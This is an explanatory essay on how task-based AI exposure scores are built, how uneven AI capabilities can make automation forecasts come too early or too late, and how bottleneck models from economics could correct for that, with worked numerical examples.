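# Uneven AI abilities and task-based forecasts of automation

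## Tasks, exposure scores and the uneven abilities of AI

Economists who study automation usually split each job into tasks, judge how well a machine could do each one, and combine the judgements into one number for the job. When the machine is AI, this number is called an exposure score. Most exposure scores now in use are based on what large language models can do. These models are the systems behind chatbots and work mainly with text.

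Many jobs require more than reading and writing. A building inspector reads codes and writes reports, but also has to spot a cracked joist while walking through a half-built house. If an AI system reads and writes like an expert but misinterprets what it sees, it is unclear what a score based on its reading and writing implies about when automation will reach the inspector's job. Such scores might still rank jobs in roughly the right order. If they don't, it matters a lot whether they make automation look too near or too far off.

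### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The task model in labour economics replaced an older one that divided workers into low-skilled and high-skilled but did not account for the work they did. In a review of the literature on predicting automation, the research group Epoch AI uses the economist David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Examples include moving an object, performing a calculation and resolving a discrepancy. A job is a bundle of tasks, and the bundle can change while the job survives. For instance, technology has transformed what secretaries do, but the job still exists.

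Much of the research takes its tasks from O\*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The current release contains 18,838 task statements and 1,016 occupational titles. A task statement often belongs to a single occupation, while about 2,000 broader "work activities" link occupations that involve similar work. Job holders and occupational experts supply ratings, such as the importance and frequency of each task, and 912 occupations have data of this kind, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026). The sociologist Handel reviewed an earlier version and thought its scope and sampling were impressive, but he found significant gaps, duplicated content and vague wording.

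Of the 52 abilities that O\*NET lists, 21 are cognitive, 12 sensory, 10 psychomotor (controlling objects) and 9 physical. The database therefore has the data for a broader score, and the narrowing mostly happens later, when researchers decide which AI to compare the work with. But Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that O\*NET's list of skills concentrates on what distinguishes one adult worker from another. It covers much less of what practically all adults can do, which can't be taken for granted in a machine.

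Some people doubt that a list of tasks can describe a job. In *Predicting AI job exposure*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compares O\*NET's descriptions to the old attempts to program image recognition as a series of logical steps. He argues that both are possible in theory, but that the real thing is too subtle to write down. The economists Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, whose exposure scores are the most cited, acknowledged in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) that it was unclear how far occupations break down into tasks, and that their analysis would largely fail if the breakdown did not represent how people work.

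"Automation" also covers at least three different things, and Epoch AI's case studies include an example of each:

- Full automation means that AI does the task without a worker. Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) studied online translators after Google introduced AI translation in 2016–2017. In the affected language pairs the value of transactions fell by about 30% relative to other pairs, mainly in routine translation, which suggests that the software had taken over the easier work.
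- Partial automation makes a worker faster. Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022) found that a code-completion tool inside Google cut programmers' iteration time by 6%.
- Deskilling lowers the skill that a task requires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 14%. The gain came from weaker and less experienced agents, while the best saw no significant benefit.

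Much of the literature on measuring automation fails to distinguish between AI speeding up a worker's tasks and AI replacing the worker, as Epoch AI complains. The distinction matters a lot for forecasting when a job will be automated, because a job in which AI speeds up every task may still need a person.

### A ranking is not a date

*GPTs are GPTs* counts a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a worker needs to complete it without lowering quality. About 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed by this definition, and 19% had half or more. The definition doesn't specify when the technology will be used, what it will cost, or whether workers will keep their jobs. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call such scores "signals, not forecasts" in *AI Exposure Scores*.

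In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five sets of scores in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three sets are theoretical, and two measure observed exposure, using records of what people use AI for. Within each set, the bureau replaced every occupation's score with its percentile rank. It then took the median rank across the theoretical sets and, separately, across the observed ones, and used a clustering algorithm to sort 831 occupations into four categories from "low" to "very high". Because this procedure keeps only the order of the scores, no occupation would change category if AI improved and every score rose by the same amount. The bureau warns that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages or adoption, and that "low" does not mean safe.

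The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes ten-year projections of employment. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that these assume technology advances at about its historical pace, with adjustments only where the evidence for a change is convincing. Of the three kinds of method that Epoch AI reviewed (rating tasks, matching them to patents and surveying experts), only surveys yield dates. Stein-Perlman and colleagues (2022) asked 738 AI researchers when AI would be technically able to do every task in certain occupations. The median answer was ten years for truck drivers and retail salespeople, and eighty years for the last occupation to become automatable. These dates are for what is possible in principle, which could differ greatly from what employers do.

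Many people read the rankings as forecasts, partly because the word "exposure" sounds like danger. Imas observes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that when people hear a job is "80% exposed", they picture 80% of the job disappearing. Imas's example is a dashboard that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built over a weekend, using a language model to score occupations by how digital they were. It went viral as a list of doomed jobs, and hardly anyone on social media repeated the caveat on Karpathy's site. Something similar happens more slowly in research. Lund and colleagues trace how later studies and policy reports keep reusing the 2023 scores, often without the limits that Eloundou and colleagues attached to them.

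Policymakers want to know who will need help and when, but no existing method can predict when AI will raise productivity on a given task by a given amount, so people use the rankings that are available. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) notes that people now use exposure indices to predict unemployment risk and direct policy attention, although different methods often give contradictory results.

If AI keeps improving, it may automate jobs in order of their exposure scores, from highest to lowest, but only if its various skills improve more or less together.

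### Uneven capability profiles

In people, basic skills come together, so an employer who interviews accountants tests their accounting and never checks whether they know that a file still exists after someone puts it in a drawer. Prunty and colleagues argue that taking basic skills for granted fails with AI, which has an uneven capability profile, meaning that it is far better at some skills than at others, in combinations that no human worker would show. Language models hold more facts than any person, but AI still sees and acts unreliably in cluttered, natural surroundings.

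To measure such profiles, Prunty and colleagues picked 18 basic capabilities and had an AI model label benchmark questions from 0 to 5 by how much of each capability they demand. From the right and wrong answers of six AI systems, they then inferred the level of demand at which each system's performance breaks down for each capability. These levels varied more between capabilities than between model families, so the unevenness seems to belong to the current technology and not to one company's product. Using an AI model to label the questions raises a worry about circularity. The model followed rubrics written by experts, which reduces this worry but does not quite remove it.

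*A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores AI on ten cognitive domains taken from research on human intelligence, also reports a highly uneven profile. It adds that developers can use a strong skill to make up for a weak one, for example by having a system with poor memory look things up in an external store. The weakness may then be hard to see from the output alone, so people generalise badly from what they have watched an AI system do. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this to missing abilities, such as noticing that a strategy is failing and switching to another, which observers assume are there because a person who did the rest so well would have them.

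The practical effect of a weak faculty is less certain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists ten faculties and gives theoretical reasons why each one matters for real work, but states that this has yet to be shown empirically. An uneven profile therefore does not yet prove that the automation of any particular job will be delayed.

The pattern is usually called "jaggedness", a name that owes much to a 2023 experiment. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues described the experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group a baseline test, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading model), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One task was to develop and market a new product. The other was a brand-strategy case in which the right answer depended on reconciling a spreadsheet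 with subtle clues in interview notes.

Consultants with GPT-4 did better on the product assignment but worse on the brand case. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), they completed 12.2% more subtasks on the product assignment, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On the brand case, 84.5% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants followed its answer.

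AI has improved a lot since GPT-4, so the percentages are out of date. The researchers also chose the brand case because AI could not easily do it, so the experiment shows that such tasks existed but not how common they were. Its more lasting lesson is that experienced professionals could not tell which kind of task they had. The unevenness appeared within a single office job, even though both assignments were desk work and neither involved inspecting a building or handling objects.

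In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and researchers still dispute whether it has any predictive value.

### Too early and too late

If AI's skills advance at different speeds, a date read off an exposure score can be wrong in either direction.

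A forecast based on exposure scores can be too early. Say the inspector's job consists of ten equally weighted tasks, eight of them reading and writing and two of them looking at buildings. AI can help with the eight, so the score is 0.8, close to the top of any ranking. Someone who takes the ranking as the order in which jobs will be automated will expect this one to go early. But the report can't be written until somebody has looked at the house. The two remaining tasks are a bottleneck, meaning that they hold back the whole job however well AI does the rest. All five of the bureau's sources treat an occupation as a collection of independent parts, so none of them takes bottlenecks into account.

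Exposure scores can also lead forecasters to expect automation too late, if AI gains a skill that the scores assume it lacks. The 2023 scores left physical skills unexposed by definition, and most of the bureau's sources leave out even image and video generation. A low score may therefore mean that AI is far from being able to do the work, or only that the raters considered a different kind of AI. Imas compares a management consultant with a long-haul truck driver. The consultant scores high, but the job combines seven or eight distinct tasks, and if AI drafts the slides, the consultant has more time for the client. The driver scores lower, but most of the job is one task, moving the truck safely from one place to another. Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run autonomous trucks on constrained routes. If that technology becomes reliable, the job could disappear all at once, and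 a score based on AI's language abilities would not have predicted it.

No single correction would fix both forecasts. Pushing every date back by ten years would improve the forecast for the inspector but worsen the one for the driver. The inspector's forecast could also be too early while AI misreads buildings, and then, once AI stops misreading them, people who had concluded that the job was safe would be expecting automation too late. Scores are also least stable for mixed jobs like this one. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and colleagues (2026) had three current models apply the 2023 rubric, the models disagreed most about supervisory work and about occupations that combine mental and physical tasks.

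There are four views on how forecasters should account for AI's uneven abilities. The first is that exposure scores are rough for any single job but good enough overall to show where automation will come first. The second is that a job's automation date depends on the required skill AI is weakest at, so a high average score matters little while AI lacks one necessary skill. The third is that forecasters should estimate dates from how hard each task is for a machine, regardless of what today's AI is good at. The fourth is that cost and adoption determine the date, since a firm may wait years after AI can do a job before it finds the change worth paying for.

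## The view that exposure scores are a sound guide

The people who build exposure scores usually claim less for them than their readers do. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021), Tolan, Pesole and colleagues write that future AI progress is "simply impossible to predict" and offer their score as "a sensible approximation to where AI may have a bigger impact". Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claim a little more in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They look for early job losses by comparing the most exposed workers with the least exposed, and state their assumption that the effects should reach the most exposed first.

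Anyone who uses exposure scores as a guide to automation has to assume that they rank several hundred occupations in roughly the right order. The scores can still be wrong about some jobs, and they don't have to predict when jobs will be automated. How plausible the assumption is depends on what goes into the scores.

### Scores built from abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, started from 10 AI applications, among them language modelling, translation, image recognition and real-time video games. They asked people recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, whether each application was related to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities. The answers fill a matrix in which $x_{ij}$ is the relatedness of application $i$ to ability $j$. The exposure of an ability is the sum over the applications:

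$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}$$

O\*NET rates how prevalent and how important each ability is in each occupation. Multiplying the two ratings gives ability $j$ a weight $W_{jk}$ in occupation $k$, and the occupation's score is the weighted average of the sums:

$$AIOE_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} W_{jk} A_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} W_{jk}}$$

Here is a small version with invented numbers, using two applications, three abilities and two occupations.

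| Ability | Related to language | Related to image recognition | Exposure of the ability | Weight for a clerk | Weight for a mason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 | 2 |
| Near vision | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Hand steadiness | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1 | 8 |

The clerk's score is (1.2 × 8 + 1.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) / 13, or 1.12. The mason's is (1.2 × 2 + 1.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 8) / 14, or 0.63. The mason scores lower because the job depends heavily on steady hands, which have little to do with either application.

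Near vision and written comprehension are equally exposed in this example, but that doesn't mean AI sees as well as it reads, because the matrix entries measure whether an application is related to an ability, not how good AI is at it. The score is also an average, so a missing ability lowers it only a little. If the exposure of hand steadiness fell to zero, the clerk's score would drop from 1.12 to 1.11 and the mason's from 0.63 to 0.51, even if neither could do the job without steady hands.

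Tolan and colleagues also go through abilities, but they replace the crowd's opinion with a measure of what AI researchers are working on. Their data cover 59 tasks in 119 occupations, drawn from two surveys of workers and from O\*NET. Six annotators marked which of 14 cognitive abilities each task inherently requires, discussed the results and then marked them again. An ability counted if at least two of them had chosen it. Writing letters, for instance, needs comprehension and communication, while carrying heavy loads needs sensorimotor interaction, attention and navigation. Combining these marks with how much of each task an occupation involves gives a weight $w_{oj}$ for every ability $j$ in occupation $o$. AI specialists then linked the same 14 abilities to 328 benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare AI systems, which gives each ability a research intensity $a_j$.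 The score multiplies the two and adds them up:

$$S_o = \sum_{j=1}^{14} w_{oj} \times a_j$$

The weights for each occupation sum to 1, as a mild allowance for jobs that need several abilities at once. Visual processing matters a lot both to a surgeon and to someone who sorts offensive images online, but the surgeon has to combine it with skilled movement, so progress in vision alone should affect the surgeon less. Dividing each weight by the total reflects this by giving vision a smaller share of the surgeon's job. Felten and colleagues' formula has nothing designed for this purpose.

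Tolan and colleagues measured research activity on AI benchmarks rather than performance because scores from different tests aren't comparable. A gain of a few points in accuracy on one test and a drop in error on another have no common unit, and scores tend to jump at breakthroughs, which makes trend lines misleading. It may also be impossible to combine two systems that excel at separate tests into one that does both. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of each year's documents in an archive of AI news, blogs and papers that mentioned it. As a check, they compared these shares with Google searches and found a correlation of 0.43, or 0.68 after leaving out the many benchmarks that hardly anyone searches for.

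This method puts every ability on one scale, but the scale measures how much attention researchers give each ability. Tolan and colleagues note that researchers tend to neglect both problems that are already solved and problems that are still too hard. Low research activity could therefore mean either that AI has mastered an ability or that it is far from doing so, and these have opposite implications for a forecast of automation.

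In the resulting ranking, office clerks, doctors and teachers are above cleaners, waiters and shop assistants. Most of the exposure comes from abilities for handling ideas, such as comprehension, and very little comes from abilities for handling physical things.

### Scores built from tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, skipped abilities and had raters judge the work itself. The raters were to imagine a worker of average expertise who has a language model, a laptop and whatever software or hardware the task description mentions, but no other physical tools. They then gave one of three labels:

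- E0, no exposure: the model saves less than half the time, or lowers the quality of the result. Work that needs a lot of contact with people in person also belongs here.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone can cut the time by at least half at equal quality, as in translating text or summarising a document of medium length.
- E2, exposure through software: the model alone isn't enough, but software built on top of it could halve the time. Raters marked tasks that needed image tools separately, as E3, and the analysis merged these into E2.

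Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose a round number because it was easy for raters to use, and a high one because they expected real savings to be smaller than estimated. Among the tasks they labelled themselves, those that passed the threshold were usually ones where the model could do the core of the work or nearly all of it.

An occupation's score can be calculated from the labels in three ways, which differ in how much E2 counts. Of the building inspector's ten tasks, eight are reading and writing. Suppose five of those eight are E1 and three are E2.

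| Weighting | What counts | Average occupation, human raters | Average occupation, GPT-4 as rater | US workers with half or more of their tasks exposed | The inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | E1 only | 0.14 | 0.14 | about 3% | 0.50 |
| β | E1 plus half of E2 | 0.30 | 0.34 | about 19% | 0.65 |
| ζ | E1 plus all of E2 | 0.46 | 0.55 | up to 49% | 0.80 |

The much-quoted 19% comes from the middle of three weightings. About 15% of all US tasks are exposed to a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% are exposed when software built around the model is included. Most of the headline figure therefore depends on the raters' guesses about software that mostly didn't exist at the time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics avoids choosing a weighting by ranking occupations on all three, once with the human ratings and once with GPT-4's, and taking the median of the six ranks.

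Scores based on direct ratings of tasks are easier to interpret than scores built from abilities, and the two can differ. The mason in the example above gets an ability-based score of 0.63 because masons need some near vision and some reading. Eloundou and colleagues list stonemasons among 34 occupations with no exposed tasks under any of their measures.

The ratings are rough. The human raters knew language models well but didn't work in the occupations, and for much of the labelling they saw only a general activity, such as "execute sales or other financial transactions", which a casino cashier does in person and an online merchant does on a computer. Barbers scored as fairly exposed, apparently because the score doesn't weight tasks by how important they are to the job. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed about direct exposure on 81% of tasks, but the correlation between their ratings was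 only 0.22. Two raters who nearly always answer "no" will agree often, even if they rarely agree on which tasks are exposed.

### The case for trusting the order

Defenders of the scores can point out that the scores don't include dates, so they can't be wrong about timing. Eloundou and colleagues say in their abstract that they make no predictions about when the technology will be developed or adopted. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it leaves open whether AI replaces workers or helps them, and Tolan and colleagues think that helping is more likely in many cases.

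This is a fair answer to anyone who reads a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of losing a job. But it concedes a lot about the scores' value as a guide to automation, because it defends only the ranking. It also omits that Eloundou and colleagues chose the 50% threshold partly because they expected adoption to be "highest and most immediate" where the productivity gain is large. That is a prediction about which work will change first, and it can turn out wrong.

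A second argument is that researchers can update the scores as AI changes. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) did this in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, a few months after ChatGPT came out. They put a weight $\alpha_i$ on each application:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \alpha_i x_{ij}$$

Setting the weight to 1 for language modelling and 0 for the other nine gives a score for language models alone. In the invented example, the clerk then scores 0.71 and the mason 0.26. With image recognition alone, the scores are 0.41 and 0.37, so the clerk is only slightly ahead. A forecaster who expects vision to improve fastest could therefore adjust the ranking without collecting new data.

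With the real matrix, the language-only scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the originals. This is reassuring for someone who trusts the ranking, since the order hardly depends on which kind of AI one has in mind. But because removing image recognition, speech recognition and seven other applications barely changed the scores, we can't learn much from them about what happens when one AI skill advances faster than another. I suspect they mainly separate mental work from physical work.

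The top of the list is less stable. Only four occupations appear in the top twenty of both rankings. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries led the original ranking, while telemarketers and university teachers of literature led the new one.

Some of the 2023 task ratings are now out of date. Their rubric assumed a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year. Tasks that involved longer documents or current facts were rated E2 because they needed extra software, but ordinary chatbots can now handle both. A forecaster can therefore bring the ratings partly up to date by moving from α towards ζ. This doesn't change the ratings of tasks that were labelled E0 because they require manual work. The official categories still use old scores. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, its theoretical sources assume AI no more recent than mid-2023.

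There is also some evidence that the scores pick out the right jobs. Epoch AI compared several of them with the early studies of customer support, programming, translation and consulting. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings were high for all four kinds of work, which is not very surprising because they were made with GPT-4 in mind. Felten and colleagues' 2021 score, which predates ChatGPT, was also high for all four. Not every score would have passed this test, since an earlier rubric by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018), which rated how suitable work was for machine learning, generally placed these jobs lower.

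Still, these are only four cases, all of them desk work that researchers studied because a language tool for it already existed. Nobody ran a matching study of low-scoring jobs, so the comparison could not have shown whether the scores wrongly mark some jobs as out of reach. The measured gains for support agents, Google's programmers and the consultants were between 6% and about 25%, mostly well below the halving of time that defines exposure. In one experiment that came close, programmers using the Copilot assistant built a small web server 55% faster. These results don't refute the ratings, because the tools were early and several of the figures cover more than one task. They support the claim that AI would affect these jobs early, but not the claimed size of the effect.

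### Checking the scores against use

Records of what people do with AI offer a more direct test. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to match each of a million conversations with Claude to the closest O\*NET task. A task counted as used if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. About 36% of occupations showed use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% did in at least three quarters. Physical therapists just reached a quarter, with use in research and patient education but not hands-on treatment. Handa and colleagues concluded that the pattern of use largely matched the 2023 ratings.

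The researchers also sorted conversations by how people worked with the model. In 57%, the user was learning or going back and forth with it, which they call augmentation. In the other 43%, the user handed the task over, which they call automation. The records don't show who the users were, so a conversation matched to a dietitian's task may come from someone planning their own dinners.

Massenkoff and McCrory turned such records into a score for each occupation. A task counts as covered if, according to the 2023 ratings, a language model could speed it up and if Claude users do it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentative use gets half. The score is the average over the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Suppose a clerk spends 50% of the day on data entry that software now sends to Claude, 30% on letters written with Claude, and 20% on paper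 files for which nobody uses Claude. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0, or 0.65.

Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97% of observed AI use fell on tasks that raters had marked as exposed in 2023, although the raters had marked only about half of all tasks. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because chatbots can't do physical work such as bricklaying. But the raters also had to sort desk work, and if they had wrongly marked much of it as unexposed, more than 3% of use should have fallen on tasks they ruled out.

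But the finished score can't provide that check, because it counts only tasks that the 2023 raters considered possible. If AI starts doing a task they ruled out, the occupation's observed exposure doesn't rise. Anyone looking for such tasks has to use the raw records.

Many tasks rated as exposed to AI show little or no recorded use. In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings cover 94% of tasks, while observed use covered 33% when Anthropic published the figures in March 2026. The raters marked authorising drug refills as fully exposed, for example, but it never appeared in the Claude data. Massenkoff and McCrory think the rating is probably right and that law, software or the need for human checks may explain such gaps. They may be correct, but the records alone can't show whether AI does a task badly or nobody has given it the task.

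Microsoft's researchers built their measure differently. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They matched each conversation to all the relevant items among O\*NET's 332 mid-level work activities, once for what the user wanted and once for what the AI did. Someone who asks how to fix a printer wants to repair equipment, for example, while the AI is giving technical advice. For the user's side, the score of occupation $i$ is

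$$a_i = \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005] \; c_j \, s_j \, w_{ij}$$

The first term is 1 if activity $j$ makes up at least 0.05% of use and 0 otherwise. The other terms are the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task ($c_j$), the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity ($s_j$), and the importance of the activity to the occupation ($w_{ij}$). The score for the AI's side is calculated the same way but leaves out physical tasks, and the published figure is the average of the two scores.

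This is the best evidence for the ranking, because the measure has a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings without using them. Tomlinson and colleagues also found that the older ratings seem to have underestimated AI's relevance to proofreaders and software developers, and that the strong link between exposure and high wages nearly disappeared, with a correlation of 0.13. Some results look strange. Baggage porters, bellhops and concierges score 0.30, slightly above computer occupations at 0.29, perhaps because answering guests' questions is the kind of thing people ask a chatbot to do.

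Observed scores also depend on people's habits. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% cut-off because it best separated the occupations, so they advise comparing occupations with each other and giving little weight to the absolute scores. The average score rose over the nine months, mainly because people tried Copilot on more kinds of work. At the start, 20 activities made up three quarters of what users wanted, and by the end it took 28. The share of tasks that the AI completed rose less, and the share of each activity it could handle stayed roughly flat. A forecaster who took the rising score as a sign that AI was catching up on its weaker skills would mostly have been measuring the wider range of work that users tried.

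## The view that the weakest required skill sets the date

The scores described so far are all averages, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. People who hold the bottleneck view think this misrepresents how jobs work. They argue that most jobs need several skills, and that AI can't finish the work if it fails at any one of them. Its average skill therefore overstates how close it is to doing the job alone. On this view, AI will be able to do that only when it has mastered the last skill the job needs.

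The argument depends on the claim that strength in one of a job's required skills can't make up for failure in another. Economists worked out the consequences of that claim long before they applied it to AI.

### From the O-ring to AI

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather made its O-rings, the rubber seals between parts, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the accident as the model for a theory of why some countries are so much richer than others. Production in this theory consists of $n$ tasks. A worker's skill $q_i$ at task $i$ is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. Leaving out capital, expected output is

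$$y = nB \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

where $B$ is output per worker if everybody performs perfectly. Because the skills multiply, small failings add up quickly. Ten tasks done at 0.95 each preserve only 0.60 of the value. If skill halves in just two tasks, say maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75% even though everyone else works as well as before.

Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good chef. The theory fits many known patterns, such as secretaries earning more at investment banks than at local branches, but Kremer admits that each pattern could have other causes.

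The economist David Autor carried the idea over to automation in 2015. In a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, Autor argues that when computers make some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, this "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain". Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, turned this into a model of a single job, which Imas sets out step by step. A worker has $h$ hours to divide among $n$ tasks, and the quality of each task is $a$ times the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the qualities. If the firm gives $k$ of the tasks to machines that work at quality $\theta$, the worker can spread the same hours over fewer tasks, and output changes as follows:

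$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n} \;\longrightarrow\; \theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Output rises if

$$\theta > \frac{ah}{n}\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

If AI takes over the building inspector's eight desk tasks and leaves the two on site, the last factor is $0.2^{0.25}$, or 0.67. AI needs only about two thirds of the quality the inspector used to reach at the desk, because the inspector now has five times as long for each on-site task. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks as if they were independent, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

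The effect in this example is too large to be believable. If AI matched the inspector's old quality at the desk, the formula would make output 25 times as high, because it assumes that looking at a joist for five times as long makes the inspection five times as good. A model in which quality levelled off with more time would probably still show a gain, but a much smaller one.

Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to whole economies and calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs. When AI replaces all of that labour, total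 output rises by only 19%. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates an economy that automates as quickly as the computer industry has done. Growth explodes around 2060 in this simulation, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

These models don't predict when any particular occupation will be automated. To get a date from them, a forecaster has to decide how strictly the weakest skill limits the job.

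### From the average to the minimum

A single formula covers the average, the minimum and everything between them. Let $a_i$ be how good AI is at skill $i$, and $w_i$ the weight of that skill in the job, with the weights summing to 1. The general weighted mean is

$$M_\rho = \left(\sum_i w_i a_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets how far one skill can make up for another. With $\rho = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $\rho$ falls, the weakest skill counts for more, and the result approaches the minimum as $\rho$ goes to negative infinity. At $\rho = 0$, the formula becomes the geometric mean. When $\rho$ is zero or negative, the whole score is zero if AI scores zero on any required skill, however small that skill's weight.

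Suppose AI scores 0.95 on language and 0.40 on perception. Job A is 90% language and 10% perception, while job B is half and half.

| $\rho$ | Kind of mean | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.895 | 0.675 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.835 | 0.563 |
| −2.33 | Jones and Tonetti's value | 0.766 | 0.510 |
| Falling without limit | Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Job A looks much closer to automation than job B in every row but the last, so the choice of $\rho$ matters a great deal, but there is little evidence to guide it. Jones and Tonetti describe how easily tasks replace each other with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which they set at 0.3. Since $\rho = (\sigma - 1)/\sigma$, this makes $\rho$ about −2.33. They base their choice on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and treat these as an upper limit. They also point out that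 computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 despite enormous growth in computing power, as one would expect if other things were limiting output. But both kinds of evidence concern industries or the whole economy, and the skills within one occupation could be much easier or much harder to substitute for each other.

The difference between the average and the minimum is easier to see in dates. Say AI's language skills become good enough for both jobs in 2027 and its perception in 2032. Someone who averages the dates by weight will expect job A to go in 2027.5 and job B in 2029.5. But AI can't do either job alone before 2032, so the forecast is 4.5 years too early for job A and 2.5 years too early for job B. With two skills, the error is

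$$(1 - w) \times (\text{date of the lagging skill} - \text{date of the leading skill})$$

where $w$ is the weight of the lagging skill. The error is largest where the lagging skill has the smallest weight. This is awkward for anyone who uses exposure scores to date full automation, because jobs with a small lagging part are near the top of the rankings, where a forecaster would feel most confident.

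The error from averaging grows as perception's weight shrinks, but it disappears when the weight is exactly zero, because the job then doesn't require perception at all. On the bottleneck view, a job that is 1% perception can't be automated until 2032, while an otherwise identical job with none can be automated in 2027. Averaging would put the two dates about 18 days apart. A forecaster who takes the bottleneck view therefore needs to know whether the job can be done without that 1%, and a rating of the skill's importance doesn't settle that.

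The date also depends on how much of each skill a job needs. Job A might need only enough perception to read a photographed meter, for which 0.40 could be plenty, while job B might require spotting hairline cracks. The skill that sets the date is the last one to reach the level the job requires, which may not be the skill AI is worst at overall.

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, built an index that partly relies on the minimum. They had four language models rate 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility and for the damage a failure could do, and combined the two ratings into a score between 0 and 1. Each task gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity. In their example, a task with four easy writing activities at 1.0 and one dangerous activity at 0 scores 0, although the average is 0.8.

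To get from tasks to occupations, however, Gao and Huang go back to a weighted average, so the inspector's eight desk tasks would again dilute the two on site. Their rules also give a zero to any activity in which a failure could seriously injure someone, no matter how capable the AI is. That zero can't be used to forecast a date, because it would stay the same after AI had mastered the skill. Autonomous trucks already carry freight on some routes, even though a driving error can kill.

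### Ways round a weak skill

Weakness matters less in some jobs than Kremer's theory assumes. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Garett Jones divides the economy into O-ring jobs, where a worker's skill greatly affects everyone else's output, and "foolproof" jobs, where two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent worker. In a foolproof job, a firm could make up for AI's mediocre skill by running more AI, so the lagging skill would not delay automation for long.

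Firms can also divide a job so that AI takes the part it is good at and a person keeps the rest. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that the outcome depends on how easily the tasks can be separated. If they separate easily, the bundle is weak, and AI takes some of the tasks while a human does the rest as a narrower job. AI improves the work without removing the worker when the bundle is strong, meaning that the tasks can't be reassigned independently. According to a talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, three things can hold a bundle together: the need to coordinate actions closely, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that an employer can only measure together.

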